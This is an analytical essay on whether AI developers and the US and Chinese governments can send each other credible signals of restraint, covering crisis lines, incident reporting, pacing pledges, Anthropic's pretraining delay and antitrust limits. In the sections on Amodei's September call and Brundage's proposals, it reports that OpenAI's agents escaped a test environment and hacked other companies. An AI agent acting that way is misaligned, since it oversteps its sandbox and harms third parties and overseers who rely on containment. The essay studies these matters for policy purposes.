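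China's record with crisis lines is a further reason for doubt. After an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter in 2001, the American ambassador struggled for hours to get anyone in Beijing to take his calls. In 2022, China suspended several military channels to protest against a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives. In 2023, its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. A government that cuts off communication to show displeasure and resolve closes the channel when it would be most useful.

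Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before they face an emergency. That seems right, and regular meetings between the same officials may do more to build that habit than communications equipment does. An official who receives an alarming message will want to know who sent it and whether that person has been reliable before.

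### What an alert would reveal

Agreeing to the incident channel was easy for any kind of government, but using it may be harder. A government that reports an accident admits that its developers lost control of something, and it may reveal how capable their models are. A government that wants to win whatever the consequences has more reason not to report accidents.

Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the United States is benign. It also thinks that a benign government would report 60 percent of serious incidents and a hostile one 20 percent. (These numbers are invented.) An alert from Washington would then raise Beijing's trust to 67 percent, enough for it to hold back in the stag hunt. If Beijing instead discovered an incident that Washington had not reported, trust would fall to 25 percent.

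A year without an alert also lowers Beijing's trust, because Beijing can't tell whether nothing happened or Washington hid an incident. If there is a 50 percent chance of a serious incident in any year, that trust falls to 34 percent.

These results depend on both sides knowing what they should report. Without a definition, a hostile government could earn credit by reporting trivial faults while hiding serious ones, and a benign government could honestly leave out an accident that its rival considered serious. If the two sides settled the details that Yuyuan Tantian wanted them to, each government could catch the other breaking its promise, so keeping the promise would be informative.

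Abiri's Caixin article suggests that the next subject should instead be what developers must do before they release a system. Testing rules are easier to observe than accidents because companies release their models publicly. But like joint safety research, such rules would be evidence of caution rather than of peaceful aims.

### Signals in the other direction

While they talked about safety, both governments also said publicly that they meant to win. Trump said of the competition with China that "whoever wins AI wins". Lonergan notes that China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump opposed global rules on AI at the Shenzhen summit where Xi was urging the two countries to coordinate on its risks.

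American actions were less friendly than the summits. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that, around the time of Trump's May visit to Beijing, the White House accused Chinese entities in a memo of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies. The State Department also punished three Chinese firms for supplying satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in foreign data centres that Chinese companies rent. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) quotes analysts who think the new curbs will test the improvement in relations.

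A Chinese official should probably give the chip restrictions more weight than the warm words, because the restrictions cost American companies sales. But they are not clear evidence of hostility, since a cautious government might also restrict chips. Domestic politics may also have been a reason, because the administration was dealing with a scandal involving the chipmaker Nvidia. The timing counts slightly against the theory that Washington was using the summit to lull China, because a government with that aim would have waited a week.

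Bessent denied any contradiction. He said that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition", and that American companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Two countries can race and still agree on precautions against accidents, so progress on the precautions is little evidence that either side wants to stop racing.

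### Has anything slowed?

These exchanges do not seem to have slowed any part of the race that outsiders can observe. The biggest American companies did not cut their planned AI spending after the September summit, and China has not softened its five-year plan. Bessent reported that Chinese buyers were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips, but he attributed this to China's effort to build its own. The new American restrictions may slow Chinese companies, but they would do so by coercion. The only voluntary restraint so far has come from companies.

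Neither government promised to slow down in the September agreement, so the lack of a slowdown does not mean the agreement failed. The Cold War hotline was worth having even though it did not slow the building of missiles either.

Making the race safer could also keep it going. According to American diplomats, China has objected that crisis lines are like seat belts for a speeding driver. China has usually raised this objection about American ships and planes near its coast, but it also applies to AI. In the RAND example, the stag hunt turns into a prisoner's dilemma when the chance of catastrophe falls below 10 percent. Suppose a good incident channel cuts that chance from 12 percent to 9 percent. If the two countries were going to race anyway, each one's expected payoff rises from 3.6 to 4.2. But if they were about to agree to hold back, which would have been worth 6 to each, each now does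 better by racing even if the other holds back.

The channel could also have the opposite effect, because both governments might learn together from real alerts that the technology is more dangerous than they had thought. Which effect is stronger depends largely on whether there are any alerts. There may be none, even if something goes badly wrong, because there is no definition of an incident and nobody has been named to answer the line.

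Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They could agree there on a short list of incidents that each country must report within, say, 48 hours. Both countries would give up some secrecy, so a government that intended to hide its accidents would have a reason to object.

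## Signals between AI developers

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project was safety-conscious, shared OpenAI's values, and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

OpenAI's 2018 charter promised that if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. A rival that believed this would have had less reason to cut corners. But the promise didn't require OpenAI to give up anything in 2018, when few people expected AGI soon, and OpenAI kept the right to decide which projects qualified. A company determined to win regardless of the risks could have made the same promise to attract idealistic researchers. OpenAI does not appear to have invoked the clause. Anthropic,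 which former OpenAI employees founded, looks like an obvious candidate for its help, but the two companies still compete for the same customers.

OpenAI made a more specific promise in July 2023, when it said it would spend a fifth of the computing power it had secured on research into controlling superintelligent AI. Less than a year later, it dissolved the team responsible for that research, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised share.

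Delaying the release of a finished model costs a developer more than making a promise. OpenAI released its GPT-2 model in stages during 2019 because it feared misuse. Anthropic had a working chatbot, Claude, before OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, but did not release it until March 2023. CSET's 2023 case study of language models treated that delay as a costly signal, since Anthropic gave up early revenue to avoid adding to the rush to release models. Helen Toner, who co-wrote the study, was on OpenAI's board, and the New York Times reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained to her that the study made OpenAI look worse than Anthropic. No rival responded to Anthropic's delay with one of its own. Few people outside Anthropic knew about the delay at the time, so it could hardly have reassured anyone.

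According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Amodei said in October that Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model for four months. Withholding a model is weaker evidence of restraint than it would have been in 2022, because AI now does much of the work of building AI. A company that keeps its best model from customers can still use it to train the next one.

### The employees' letter

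On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta among their employers and Amodei among the signatories. Within a day, more than 1,200 people had signed. The signatories asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case this became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

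Signing required little sacrifice from them. Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording, so its employees were not defying their boss. OpenAI also endorsed the letter as a company, but its statement, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, put the need for pacing "at some point in the future". Nobody offered to slow down. A company determined to win the race could also have endorsed the letter, hoping that the US government would one day use the tools on its rivals.

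Rivals could still learn something from the names. A company can easily issue a statement about risk, but it would find it harder to get hundreds of its engineers to pretend they are afraid. Those engineers would also be the first to notice if their employer secretly broke an agreement.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the developers' position as "the classic prisoner's dilemma", because AI may be safer if everyone slows down but a company that slows down alone risks defeat. Both are also true in a stag hunt, where reassurance might be enough to secure cooperation. The signatories did not say whether their companies would slow down if they were certain that the others had.

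### Nine hours in September

Amodei published his call for a slower pace on 12 September. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI research and that OpenAI had revealed in July that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked other companies. He proposed that developers give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

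Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed the Anthropic CEO's call for a slowdown the same day, as Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed it that day. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest developers took nine hours to endorse a slower pace.

The companies could make these endorsements whether or not they intended to slow down. A company that is behind gains if the leader slows down, and after the first two had agreed, a third would have looked reckless if it refused. The offer also suited Anthropic. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time without loss of commercial advantage, which for the company in front means keeping its lead. German leaders rejected Britain's naval proposals of 1907 because they saw them as an attempt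 to preserve Britain's naval lead.

Even sincere endorsements might not have been enough for four companies. Suppose each company is 80 percent confident that any one of its three rivals will hold back, and the rivals decide independently. It would then see only a 51 percent chance that all three hold back.

Anthropic's unilateral promise to admit evaluators was better evidence. The evaluators are supposed to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments and to report incidents, so a company with something to hide would not want them. Anthropic also gives something up by admitting them, because outsiders will see how it trains its models. It has since started working with some evaluators. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), a White House accord has advocated similar steps for the whole industry.

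### What competitors may agree

Nine days after the essay, a lawsuit accused four companies of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers (AP, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

American competition law forbids agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrain trade. A company can legally slow down on its own, even if it does so because it expects others to follow. It takes a much bigger legal risk if it tells a rival "we will pause if you do", which is the promise that players in a stag hunt most need to make.

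Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that it could not justify the ban by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. There are reasons to be strict about agreements between competitors. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduced pollution, and the companies settled the case.

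The AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it "a ruse". Other lawyers doubt that the companies need an exemption. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, says that existing procedures leave more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. For example, companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask whether the department would sue.

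Joint safety research probably fits within those procedures more easily than an agreement to delay products, which resembles cartel behavior. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether an agreed slowdown should count as ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection. A statute requiring every developer to wait would avoid the problem, because the companies would not have to agree on anything.

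Rivals may also lobby the government together, even for rules that would reduce competition. This helps explain why the companies address far more of their signals to Washington than to each other.

### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

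Anthropic is reassigning staff as well as delaying a release. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that it had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. Reassigning staff is harder to fake than a release date, since those people can't build models while they do other work. But better security also protects Anthropic's business, so a purely commercial company would have done some of this work too. Investors do not seem to have minded the changes. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened, though share prices move for many reasons. If restraint raises a company's value, a company that cares only about money will also show restraint.

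Outsiders also can't see what Anthropic would have done otherwise. In the comments on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether the company had simply finished one round of pretraining and needed its chips for the next stage. Another replied that someone would blow the whistle on such a public lie.

The embedded evaluators could make such an announcement more credible. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 40 percent chance that Anthropic is sincerely cautious. It thinks a cautious company would announce such a delay 80 percent of the time, and a reckless one 60 percent of the time, because the announcement is good publicity and may require no sacrifice. The announcement then raises the rival's estimate only to 47 percent. If evaluators confirmed that Anthropic had planned to start in November, the rival might think a reckless company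 would delay a planned start only 20 percent of the time. If it still put the figure for a cautious company at 80 percent, its estimate would rise to 73 percent.

Anthropic's delay does very little to slow AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic is continuing smaller experiments in the meantime, and its rivals are not waiting.

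A first step can be a good signal without slowing anything, as long as a company bent on winning would refuse to take it. Six weeks looks short by that standard too. Suppose two companies want to find out whether they could trust each other with a joint one-year pause. In Kydd's model, a six-week first step separates sincere companies from insincere ones only if each company puts the chance that the other is sincere between about 5.2 and 5.8 percent. If they put it at 20 percent, the first step would have to last about five months, because a company bent on winning would accept losing six weeks for a one-in-five chance of tricking its rival into losing a year.

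Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. It wants a law that would make every developer wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested 14-day and 60-day waits in a model by the AI Futures Project. In that model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126, because researchers carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped to gain "even an extra year or two". The mathematician Olle Häggström had compared the September plan to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, says he overstated the slowdown and should have written 85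 instead of 50.

No rival appears to have matched either the delay or the wait. OpenAI paused training earlier in the year, but only after its agents had attacked other companies, and even a reckless developer might have paused then.

### Limits and measurements

On the day of Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web described the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

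OpenAI gives up nothing until others accept the proposal. A limit also stops the first company to reach it and lets the others catch up, so a company that expected to be second would have a selfish reason to suggest one.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring a model's capability by its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing between eight equally likely words, so lower is better. Eight days before the proposal, OpenAI had published a record of how well its own base models predict text.

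Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model learns from trial and error. Similarly, after the Washington treaty of 1922 limited battleships, navies competed in building cruisers instead.

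Mowshowitz (2026) says in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic "has reciprocated", and thinks perplexity could be useful as one of several measures. This exchange is the clearest case in 2026 of one developer responding to another's gesture with a similar one. Each revealed a little about its progress, which a company with a secret lead would have preferred to hide. But each chose what to publish, and neither has to slow development as a result.

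### Fear and profit

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that a company was seeking rules that served its own interests. Big developers can afford audits and evaluators more easily than start-ups. Karpf noted that when Amodei first asked for a slowdown, Anthropic was preparing to go public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion.

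Some details fit this theory badly. A company trying to capture its regulator would usually want a weak federal law that overrode stricter state laws, and protection from lawsuits for anyone who complied. Amodei opposes both in passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He wants states to be free to go further than the federal government and companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause. He has only stated these positions, but Anthropic would be subject to the resulting rules if Congress took his advice.

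Amodei also says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, and Constantin reports that his examples include turning away Chinese-controlled companies. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even though it hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no real choice. Nolan reports that a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety went further, declaring in November that Anthropic was not a safe developer.

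Commercial motives may even be useful, and Amodei's theory of a "race to the top" relies on them. He asks recruits who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. After a few recruits have done this, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. This doesn't require the companies to trust each other. But it works best for the leading company, and Amodei admits that staying ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one to be responsible and one to build superintelligence.

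Competition for staff can encourage AI developers to adopt practices that attract staff, such as admitting outside evaluators. It is much less likely to spread a long pause, because a company that stops for a year loses the customers and investors who pay for the staff. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) describes the general problem that developers can send undemanding signals without changing their behaviour, while signals that require large sacrifices may be incompatible with staying competitive.

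### Brundage's case for proof

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argues that developers will keep cutting corners until they can prove to each other that they aren't dangerous. Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, says outsiders should be able to be highly confident of four things about a developer:

- It will not cause a catastrophe by accident, help others to cause one, or let thieves steal technology that they could use for one.
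- What it says about risks and safeguards is complete and accurate.
- What it says about how people use its technology is complete and accurate.
- It does not plan to harm others, and if this changed, there would be visible signs early enough for others to act.

Brundage's "benign" demands more than the equivalent term in the game models, where a player only has to prefer mutual cooperation. OpenAI presumably did not want its agents to hack anyone in July, but they did, so it failed the first of his four tests. A developer can pass all four and still intend to bankrupt its competitors, because his definition leaves out economic harm.

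Developers would find this hard to prove for the same reasons that AI treaties are hard to verify. Even cars are hard to check. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that cheated on emissions tests. Brundage suggests that developers could share information gradually as trust grows, much as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their perplexity figures, or let neutral auditors confirm a claim without publishing the evidence. He also wants governments to track computing power, since nobody can trust a developer that might have a second, secret project.

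His most original proposal is a worldwide system of rewards for whistleblowers. If 100 people know about a secret training run, and each has an independent 2 percent chance of reporting it, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one will. A large enough reward might make each person more likely to report, though it might also tempt people to invent violations or leak valuable technology.

Brundage proposes starting with well-publicised trials, modelled on a 1988 experiment in which American and Soviet scientists tested ways of measuring each other's underground nuclear explosions. He thinks that rival armed forces might eventually test each other's AI, but that companies should go first. Anthropic's use of evaluators is a small trial of this kind. It is relevant mainly to the second and third items on his list, and would be more reassuring if OpenAI and Google had evaluators too.

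### How Beijing hears the companies

Some Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo as an extension of American power, even though it only played a board game and was made by a London company with an American owner. If Beijing still thinks this way, it might also interpret a company's restraint as American restraint.

A six-week pause by Anthropic alone seems unlikely to reassure Chinese planners who worry about the best American model. OpenAI and Google could continue while Anthropic waited, and the Pentagon could buy from them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that the best American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks would be a good part of that lead, but the lead would shrink only if every leading American developer waited.

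Some acts that might reassure OpenAI could also alarm Beijing. Anthropic is using its six-week delay partly to stop others from stealing its model, and China is an obvious suspect. In the essay announcing the delay, Amodei also writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, had already warned that China also listens when developers seek support in Washington by talking about the Chinese threat.

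Lifland recommends that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international deal. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. A national pause would be much better evidence of serious intent than Anthropic's delay, because it would use up some of the American lead and a government bent on dominance would be very reluctant to order it. Beijing would still want to check that every data centre had stopped.
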